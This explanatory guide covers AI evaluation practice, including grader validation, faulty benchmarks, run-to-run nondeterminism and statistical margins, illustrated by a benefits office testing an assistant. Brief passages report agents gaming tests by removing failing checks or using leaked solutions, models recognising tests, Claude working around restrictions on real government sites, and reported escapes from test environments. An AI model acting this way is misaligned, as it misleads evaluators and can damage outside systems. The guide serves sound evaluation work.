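OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* reports that strong model graders agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This is encouraging for questions of preference, such as which of two replies is more helpful, but it is much weaker evidence that a grader can tell whether an explanation applies the right income limit. Results from other tasks are similarly hard to transfer. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to screen papers for their review and checked it against human labels on 50 of them. It had an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of selected papers that were relevant with the share of relevant papers that were selected. Human reviewers then checked the 522 papers the model had selected and kept 445. Bean and colleagues describe no similar check on the 1,667 it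 rejected.

### Checking a model grader against people

An agreement rate can look good even if the grader is useless. Suppose experts read 200 of the assistant's explanations and find 180 acceptable and 20 faulty. A grader that passed every explanation would agree with them 90% of the time without catching a single fault. Now suppose the office's model grader gives these results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
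|---|---|---|
| Experts find it acceptable (180) | 170 | 10 |
| Experts find it faulty (20) | 8 | 12 |

This grader agrees with the experts on 182 of the 200, or 91%. That is only one point better than passing everything, but it catches 12 of the 20 faults. A statistic called Cohen's kappa shows the difference by allowing for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

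The experts pass 90% of the explanations and the grader passes 89%. If their judgements were unrelated, they would both pass an explanation 80.1% of the time and both fail it 1.1% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or 0.52. Kappa is zero for the grader that passes everything.

The office should still look at the two kinds of error separately, because a single number can't show which kind matters more. This grader misses 40% of faulty explanations. While the assistant is doing well, that barely affects the overall score. The grader reports that 89% of explanations are acceptable, and the true figure is 90%. But if a bad update reduces the true figure to 60% and the grader keeps making errors at the same rates, it will report about 73%, and the office will see only about half of the decline.

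Anthropic, the Network and Steunebrink each describe parts of a procedure for checking a grader. The office could combine them like this:

1. Write separate scoring instructions for each quality, such as whether the explanation uses the current rules and whether an applicant could understand it.
2. Draw a representative sample of the assistant's explanations, and add extra faulty ones if faults are rare.
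3. Have two experts grade the sample independently, without seeing the model's grades. If they often disagree, the instructions are probably too vague for a model as well.
4. Run the model grader on the same explanations and count each kind of error.
5. Revise the grader's instructions using one part of the sample, then check them on a part that nobody used for the revisions.
6. Repeat the check whenever the grader's model or instructions change, or the assistant starts to write differently.

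*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends piloting a grader against human judges and testing it with control submissions. The office could use explanations in which it has planted faults, such as one that cites last year's income limit.

Once the office knows how far off its grader is, it can correct for the error. The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines many model grades with a few human ones. Suppose the model grader passes 80% of all 400 explanations. Experts grade a random 100 of them and pass 76, while the model grader passes 82 of the same 100. The model grader's pass rate on the sample is six points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 400 is 74%. The experts read only a quarter of the explanations, but the estimate no longer depends on the model grader being right.

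### How faulty tests mislead

Errors in a test can affect scores more than any difference between models. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research, and later scored 95%. Anthropic describes three kinds of fault in the test. The grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and other tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. The model was the same both times, so someone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated it.

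Anthropic gives only the combined effect of fixing these faults and loosening the scaffold, so some of the 53-point increase may have come from giving the model a better set-up. That is a legitimate change, but it is different from correcting grading errors.

Sometimes a grader penalizes a system for doing what it was told. Anthropic reports that METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in which agents were told to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. In another case, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

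The benefits office could face a similar problem. If the assistant notices that an applicant qualifies under a rule the original caseworker overlooked, the grader will mark "eligible" as wrong. An expert who reviews the disagreement should correct the known label. But if the assistant has exploited a gap the office never intended to leave, the managers will have to decide what the right answer is.

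Steunebrink reports that audits have found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including brittle or incomplete graders and a lack of statistical tests.

### Leaked answers, shortcuts and models that recognise a test

Other faults make a system look better than it is. If a public benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can do well by remembering them. Testers reduce this risk by keeping cases private. NIST has started to do this on a larger scale, with a programme that grades models on data that only NIST can access (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

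The office's applications are confidential, so they are unlikely to be in any training data, provided the contract stops the vendor from training on them. A greater danger is that an archived application may contain the answer, in a decision letter, a caseworker's note or a payment record. The assistant could read it there and score close to 100%, then do much worse on live applications, which don't contain the answer. The office should restore each file to the state it was in on the day it arrived.

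A system can also pass a test by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. It might find a solution file left in the test environment, or remove a check that it is failing. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from shortcuts and METR stopped counting them.

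Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The Network advises evaluators to report any such signs alongside the score, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The office can at least remove obvious clues that the assistant would never meet in use, such as applicants who are all called "Test Person" or files that all have the same date.

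### Debugging and reading the logs

Most of these faults don't show in the overall score, so someone has to look at the individual trials. The Network advises starting with small runs to check that the system, grader and records all work before doing a full run. The office might begin with ten applications and read all ten transcripts. If it finds that the assistant cannot open scanned attachments in the test environment, it avoids running another 390 trials with the same fault.

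Evaluators should keep two sets of logs, one of the system doing the task and one of any model grader scoring it. Without the second, the office could see that an explanation failed but not why the grader failed it. The Network also recommends recording the model version, the company serving it, the version of the test code and all the settings. Evaluators should label each log as a debugging run or the final run. Otherwise, an office that has run the test 12 times may later be unable to tell which run produced the score in its report, or whether someone picked the best score.

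Evaluators can't read thousands of transcripts in full, so they also search them automatically. They can use code to find set phrases, such as a refusal to answer, and a model to find behaviour that is harder to define, such as cheating. A model used this way is a grader, so the office has to check its results against human labels, as it does for other model graders. For fuller methods of log analysis, the Network refers evaluators to a joint paper by the UK and US government AI institutes and to another by Kirgis and colleagues.

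Debugging also gives testers many chances to influence the result, for example by looking for faults only among the failed trials. The Network describes preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start testing the model. The office could decide in advance which transcripts it will read and what would justify correcting a label.

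### Keeping a test away from the real world

An agent that can use tools can do real damage during a test. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

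For protection, evaluators usually run the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, so that it cannot affect anything outside. The Network also advises evaluators to turn off internet access unless the test needs it. This helps validity as well as safety, because an agent with internet access may be able to look up the answers.

If the benefits office tested its assistant with old applications on the live case system, the assistant could reopen a closed claim or send a refusal letter to someone who has been receiving the benefit for years. The office should therefore test it on a copy of the case system that cannot send letters or make payments.

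Isolation can make a test less realistic, however. If the assistant normally looks up the rules on a government website, cutting off the internet removes part of its job. The office could put a saved copy of the website in the sandbox, with the rules that applied when each application arrived. The assistant would still have to find the right rule, and the correct answer would stay the same each time the office repeated the test.

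## Why the same test gives different results on different runs

If the benefits office runs its 400 applications through the assistant five times in one week, it might get 360, 355, 362, 358 and 361 correct labels, even though nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the applications. Some of that variation is deliberate, because language models choose their words partly at random. The rest comes from the provider's servers, the tools and computers the assistant works with, and the grader.

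### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a weighted random choice, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before it applies softmax:

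probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. Suppose the assistant is about to write its label for a confusing application, and at temperature 1 it has a 60% chance of starting with "eligible", 30% with "needs" and 10% with "not". Changing the temperature gives these probabilities:

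| First word of the label | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "eligible" | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| "needs" (a caseworker) | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| "not" (eligible) | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software takes the most probable token instead. In theory, the assistant would then label any given application the same way on every run, so temperature 0 seems like the obvious setting for a test.

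Lowering the temperature can change the score as well as the variation between runs. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of choosing the correct label on each of 20 borderline applications. At temperature 1 it gets about 12 right, and at temperature 0 it gets all 20. If the correct label instead has a 40% chance and one wrong label has the other 60%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the expected number of correct labels from eight to zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias the estimate or merely move the variation from repeated trials to differences between cases.

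Changing the temperature greatly changed one model's score in a large experiment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and at 0. The office should therefore test at the temperature the assistant will use in practice.

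The office cannot choose the temperature on many newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Anthropic models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that two recent Gemini models ignore the setting instead. That is worse for the office, because it could record "temperature 0" in its report when the model had sampled as usual.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

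Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that even at temperature 0, identical inputs may produce different outputs. The reason is that computers round.

Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the total. This happens because the computer rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits could add 1,000, 4 and 4 in two ways. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Neither result is the exact total of 1,008.

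Real chips usually keep more digits while they add, so their errors are smaller. But a model's score for each token depends on a huge number of such sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of the sums changes from one request to the next mainly because of other people's requests. The lab rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processor cores finish at unpredictable times, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time.

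A server processes requests from several users together in batches. In a large batch, each core can do all the sums for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single request's sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. Grouping the numbers differently can change how the result is rounded. Sending the same batch again would produce the same answers, but the benefits office controls only its own requests, so its assistant might label the same application differently on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet Sunday night.

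Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting distinct answers exaggerates how much a test score would vary.

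The lab fixed this by rewriting the software to do each request's sums in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to software that had not yet been optimized. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second widely used serving system adopted the approach.

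An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers can use this remedy, but the benefits office can't because it rents a commercial model. Even with the effect of batch size fixed, results can still vary if the hardware changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips could alter a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

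Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, call the randomness that remains at temperature zero a model's "background temperature". This randomness doesn't affect all cases equally. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly matters for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. The assistant will probably give a clear application the same label every time, but its label for an application with contradictory payslips may change between trials. Longer answers are also more likely to differ, because each additional token is another point where two trials can diverge.

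### From one token to a different score

Once two trials differ by one token, everything the model writes afterwards can differ too, because it is working from different text. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in two trials of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages. The trials were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first trial searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

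Across 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks on a 500-task test. Setting the temperature to 0 made the runs diverge later but did not make the scores steadier. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at zero. If a developer ran each version of a system once and the score rose from 31% to 33%, the increase might be due only to chance.

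Simpler tests also vary between runs. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil and colleagues (2025) tested five models through providers' programming interfaces, with settings that should have made them deterministic. They ran eight tasks ten times each with every model, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. That was the largest variation among the 40 pairings of model and task, so most pairings presumably varied less. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, describes the usual variation as a few points.

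Scores on individual tasks can vary much more between runs than the total score. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that do office work in business software. On one long task, the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the testers had reset the software to an identical state before each run. The paper picked out this extreme case, but it fits the explanation that early differences can grow over the many decisions in a long task.

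### Tools, time limits and computing power

An agent's environment can also change between runs. If the office tests on the live government website instead of a saved copy, an editor may rewrite a page after the first run, or the site may be down during one of the runs.

A simulated user is harder to keep the same between runs. If the office wants to test how the assistant asks applicants for missing documents, it may have a second language model play the applicant. That model also samples its words, so it might mention a second job in its first reply in one trial, and only when asked in the next. The assistant then faces two different conversations in what the office counts as one test case. A fixed script would remove this difference, but it couldn't respond sensibly to a question its writer hadn't expected.

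Computing resources affect test scores more than most testers would guess. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents do technical work on a computer. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its own infrastructure. The test's designers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers stopped a task the moment it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's servers let tasks exceed it briefly.

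Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources, from the strict limit to no limit:

| Resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No change beyond ordinary noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 percentage points |

Extra computing resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the extra resources made the test easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software packages, which works when there is plenty of memory. With little memory, the task crashes before the model has written any of its solution, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

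The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

Repeating the test on the same servers doesn't remove this kind of difference. If the vendor tests the assistant with plenty of memory and the office runs it with little, the vendor's scores will tend to be too high, and even an average of a hundred runs could mislead the office.

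Time limits can also make results vary between runs. If the office allows 60 seconds per application and the provider's servers are slow one morning, some trials that would have succeeded in the evening will run out of time. Anthropic has seen pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect properly. It suggests running tests at several times and on several days.

The office also has to decide how to count trials that crash. If eight of the 400 crash and the assistant labels 360 of the others correctly, its score is 90% with the crashes counted as failures and 92% without them. Large companies face the same choice. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure issues, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. A sensible rule would be to rerun trials that crashed because of the test equipment, and to count as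 failures any crashes that would also happen in daily use. The office should write the rule down before it sees the scores.

### Variation in the grader

Model graders are inconsistent because they also sample tokens and run on shared servers. Suppose the office's grader always gives the same verdict on 360 of the assistant's 400 explanations but passes each of the other 40 half the time. Two gradings of the same explanations would typically differ by four or five passes, or about one percentage point.

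The office can measure how much the grader's scoring varies without running the assistant again. It stores the explanations from one run and has the grader score them several times. Any change in the total must come from the grader, because the explanations are the same each time.

### What seeds and stored responses guarantee

Some providers let developers set a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. With the same seed, the software should make the same choices even at a high temperature. But a seed fixes only the draws, and rounding can still change the probabilities. Suppose the software picks "eligible" whenever its draw falls below that token's probability, and the draw is 0.6000. If rounding moves the probability from 0.6001 to 0.5999, the same draw produces a different label.

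OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* and guides from Microsoft and Cohere describe what developers can expect from a seed:

| Provider | What it offers | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A seed, and a "fingerprint" that identifies the server configuration | A best effort, with no guarantee |
| Google Cloud | A seed | A best effort, with no guarantee |
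| Microsoft | A seed and a fingerprint | No guarantee; some variation is "not uncommon" even when both match |
| Cohere | A seed | In the guide's example, the same seed returns the same text |

OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether developers should use the seed and the fingerprint. In late November 2026, its technical reference marked both as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommends them for "(mostly) deterministic outputs". The office can record a seed where one is available, but it shouldn't design a test that depends on it.

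Keeping every transcript gives the office a firmer guarantee, because anyone can recount the correct labels and get exactly 360. An auditor can also apply a stricter grader to the same outputs, or check what the assistant read before it refused a particular applicant. But transcripts can't show what the assistant would do on another run, and reusing stored responses can hide variation. If the harness saves answers and reuses them for identical applications, five runs will give the same results because only the first used the model.

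Resuming a stored conversation is less reliable than reading it. Claude Fable 5.2's stored reasoning works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. If an outside auditor continued one of the office's conversations from an unlinked account, Anthropic's software would drop the earlier reasoning, but the request would still succeed. The auditor might then mistake the answer for a fair repetition, even though the model had less to work from.

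### Repeating a computation and repeating a conclusion

Exact repetition, which means getting the same output token for token, helps developers find faults because they can reproduce an error and check whether a correction removed it. But *GYROval* points out that it doesn't make a test valid. For example, a deterministic assistant could misread the same payslip on every run.

For most decisions, the office needs the conclusion to stay the same when someone repeats the test, even if the wording of every explanation changes. Its five runs at the start of the week scored between 355 and 362. All five support the claim that the assistant labels at least 85% of these applications correctly, which requires a score of at least 340. But the assistant beat a rival's score of 359 in some runs and not in others.

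*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The researchers could not set GPT-5's temperature. The model produced the same number of valid test cases in every run for only 33 of the requirements, but its overall success rate was always close to 96%. Three runs of one model are not much evidence, but they support the researchers' conclusion that the method works about equally well each time.

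A repeated result is more convincing when more of the test's circumstances have changed. If the office reruns the same 400 applications on the same afternoon, it learns mainly about sampling and server noise. If another team tests the assistant on a different day, with its own harness and newly drawn applications, and also finds that the assistant gets at least 85% right, the office has much better reason to expect the same accuracy on next month's applications.

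## How many cases and how many runs a result needs

If the benefits office publishes its score of 90%, a reader could take it to mean that the assistant gets about 90% of those 400 applications right, or that it will get about 90% of all similar applications right. AI 800-3, a statistical report that NIST published in February 2026, gives the two quantities separate names. Its authors, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish them like this:

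- **Benchmark accuracy** is the expected share of correct answers on the fixed set of cases in the test. "Expected" means the average over an unlimited number of runs.
- **Generalized accuracy** is the expected share of correct answers over the wider population of cases from which the test cases come.

If the office drew its 400 applications at random, the assistant's average score on them is a fair estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but it could be further off for generalized accuracy. The score can differ from benchmark accuracy only because the assistant happened to answer better or worse than it usually does on those applications. It can differ from generalized accuracy for that reason and also because the 400 applications happened to be easier or harder than usual.

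Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) drew this distinction before NIST named it. It proposed treating test questions as drawn from an unseen "question universe" and estimating the average score across it. The article summarizes a paper by Anthropic researcher Evan Miller, the source of much of the mathematics below.

The office needs generalized accuracy to decide whether to use the assistant, because the assistant will sort new claims, not the 400 the office has already closed. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the cases in the benchmark matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. For the office, the closest equivalent is a regression test.

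### What repeated trials can and cannot reduce

Suppose a test has n cases with K trials each, and p is the assistant's chance of success on a given case. If the cases are independent, then:

variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy = (variance of p between cases + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either way. If the office repeated the evaluation many times with new applications, the score would fall within that margin of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

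The variance of p between cases is large when some applications are much harder than others. The mean of p(1 − p) measures how much results vary between trials of the same case. For a single application, p(1 − p) is zero if the assistant is always right or always wrong, and highest if it is right half the time.

For benchmark accuracy, the between-case part disappears, because nobody is drawing new cases:

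variance of the estimate of benchmark accuracy = (mean of p(1 − p) / K) / n

Suppose the assistant always succeeds on 300 of the 400 applications and succeeds half the time on the other 100. Its average accuracy is 87.5%. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for each of the 100 unstable applications and zero for the rest, so its mean is 0.0625. The variance of p between cases is 0.0469. With one trial each, the variance of the generalized estimate is (0.0469 + 0.0625) / 400, which gives a standard error of 1.65 percentage points and a margin of 3.2 points.

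| Trials per application | Margin for generalized accuracy | Margin for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| No limit | 2.1 points | 0 |

Repeated trials average out the random variation in the assistant's answers to each application, so the office can measure the assistant's benchmark accuracy as precisely as it likes. But repeating the same 400 applications can't show whether they happen to be easier than usual. The office can bring the generalized margin below 2.1 points only by testing new applications.

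The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy can change a decision. Suppose a rival assistant averages 89.5% over five runs, two points higher than the first assistant, with about the same variation. Combining the two assistants' benchmark margins gives a margin of 1.5 points for the difference, so the rival is better on these 400 applications. Combining their generalized margins gives 3.4 points, so the office can't yet say that the rival is better on applications in general.

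New cases usually improve precision more than repeats do. The office could spend 2,000 trials on 400 applications five times each, for a margin of 2.4 points, or on 2,000 different applications once each, for a margin of 1.4. The catch is that every new application needs a correct label. For a fixed budget, the best number of trials per case is:

K = √((cost of a new case / cost of a trial) × (within-case variance / between-case variance))

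If a senior caseworker's decision costs $30 and a trial costs 30 cents, this comes to about 12 trials per application. If reliable labels already exist, so that adding an application costs little more than a trial, the office should use as many applications as it can and run each one once.

### Calculating the margin from real results

The office can calculate the standard error without knowing p for any application. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the trials for each case and calculating the standard error from those averages. With five trials each, the office would divide the standard deviation of its 400 averages by the square root of 400. Treating the 2,000 trials as 2,000 separate applications would give a margin of 1.4 points instead of the correct 2.4.

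For benchmark accuracy, the office needs at least two trials per application, since a single trial can't show how much the result varies. It should keep the result of every trial, not only the totals, because the spread of its five total scores gives a poor estimate of that variation. Wang simulated a test with 100 questions and five runs. The estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on how often each question's answers disagreed.

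The office should also avoid lowering the temperature to make the runs agree. Suppose that at temperature 0 the assistant always gets 50 of the unstable applications right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its accuracy is still 87.5%, and every run gives the same score. But all the variation is now between cases, so the generalized margin is 3.2 points no matter how many trials the office runs. At the old temperature, five trials would have reduced it to 2.4 points. Wang found a similar shift in comparisons between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variation was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

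### Whether 20 to 50 cases are enough

Anthropic's January 2026 guide advises developers to start with 20 to 50 cases. If an assistant gets 80% of them right in a single run, the margin of error for its generalized accuracy is about 18 points with 20 cases and 11 points with 50. A score of 40 out of 50 is therefore compatible with a generalized accuracy from about 69% to 91%.

A set that small can show the large effects of early changes, but not whether the assistant meets an 85% requirement. Miller's paper, also from Anthropic, suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions in order to detect a three-point difference between two models.

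**Power analysis** is the calculation behind Miller's figure. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. An evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable rate of false alarms (usually 5%) and the desired power (usually 80%). With those usual choices, and with both systems answering the same cases, Miller's formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (between-case variance of the difference + within-case variance of A / K + within-case variance of B / K) / (smallest difference)²

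Miller's main example requires 969 cases to detect a difference as small as 0.03 between two systems, assuming that the between-case variance of the difference is 1/9 and that there is no variation within cases. Miller describes these inputs as fictional but reasonable, so the recommendation of 1,000 cases is a rough guide and depends on how much the two systems vary.

Suppose the office wants to choose between two assistants that both vary like the one in the table and tend to do badly on the same applications (a correlation of 0.5). To detect a three-point difference, it needs about 1,500 applications with one trial each, or about 630 with five trials each. However many trials it runs, it needs at least about 410 applications. With only 400 applications and five trials each, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 3.8 points.

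The office should do this calculation before it pays for the test. If the two assistants cost the same and a difference of two points would decide the contract, a test that can detect only differences of 3.8 points or more probably won't show which is better, and the office would be better off collecting more applications first.

Repeated trials are especially useful in comparisons like this one. Wang measured the variation in more than 100,000 pairings of models across many tests. Variation between answers to the same question was usually larger than variation between questions, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the total scores of two typical models from one run must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Averaging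 many trials and comparing the models problem by problem lowers that to between two and four points. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for graded explanations.

Published advice on the number of runs often concerns only benchmark accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate, from the typical spread between their runs on SWE-bench Verified, that a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Those figures cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so after 36 runs of each version a developer may be confident that the new one is a point better on those tasks but still not know whether it is better at repairing other software.

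### Why the usual margin fails in small samples

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Miller recommends this approach for tests with many questions. The approximation gets worse as the number of cases falls, and in *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should not rely on it with fewer than a few hundred cases.

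They simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The failures are easiest to see when a system gets nearly everything right. If the assistant sorts 20 out of 20 applications correctly, the estimated p(1 − p) is zero, so the margin is zero too, even though 20 applications are too few to show that the assistant never makes mistakes.

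One remedy is the Wilson interval. For an observed accuracy a on n cases, with z = 1.96, it runs between:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct labels | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 87% to 93% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely and then updates it with the results. For 20 correct out of 20, this interval is almost the same as Wilson's.

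In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also chose the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail score, based on separate simulations with 15 to 100 cases. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results, so if all 20 results are correct, every new sample will also be perfect and the bootstrap will estimate no uncertainty.

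The choice between the two methods matters for subgroups, such as the 20 or so self-employed applicants in a random sample. If the assistant happened to get all 20 right, the usual formula would not show that it might still get one in seven such cases wrong. The choice makes little difference to the office's overall score, because the two methods nearly agree at 400 cases.

The Wilson interval assumes one pass/fail result for each case, so the office can't apply it directly to averages over five trials. It also assumes that the cases are independent.

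### Related cases

Many test sets contain groups of related cases. Suppose the office's 400 applications come from the staff of 40 employers, ten from each, and every employer has its own payslip layout. If the assistant can't read one layout, it may get all ten applications from that employer wrong. Ten related applications therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

A quantity called the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results from one source are. It is 0 if two applications from the same employer are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if applications from the same employer always give the same result. When each source contributes m cases, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

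design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Even a low ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The one-trial margin for generalized accuracy then grows from 3.2 points to 4.5, and the 400 applications provide only as much information as about 210 unrelated ones. The margin for benchmark accuracy is mostly unaffected, because the employers are fixed along with the applications, but it can grow if a fault affects many trials together, such as a server problem during one run.

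Once the results are in, evaluators can calculate a clustered standard error. The calculation adds to the ordinary variance whenever two cases from the same source both score above average or both below it. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each test.

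*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much a score's reliability can depend on the number of sources its problems come from. GSM-Symbolic creates many versions of the same school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems and found that the standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, although they looked as narrow as they did with 100.

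The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The typical ρ was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for the templates. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set.

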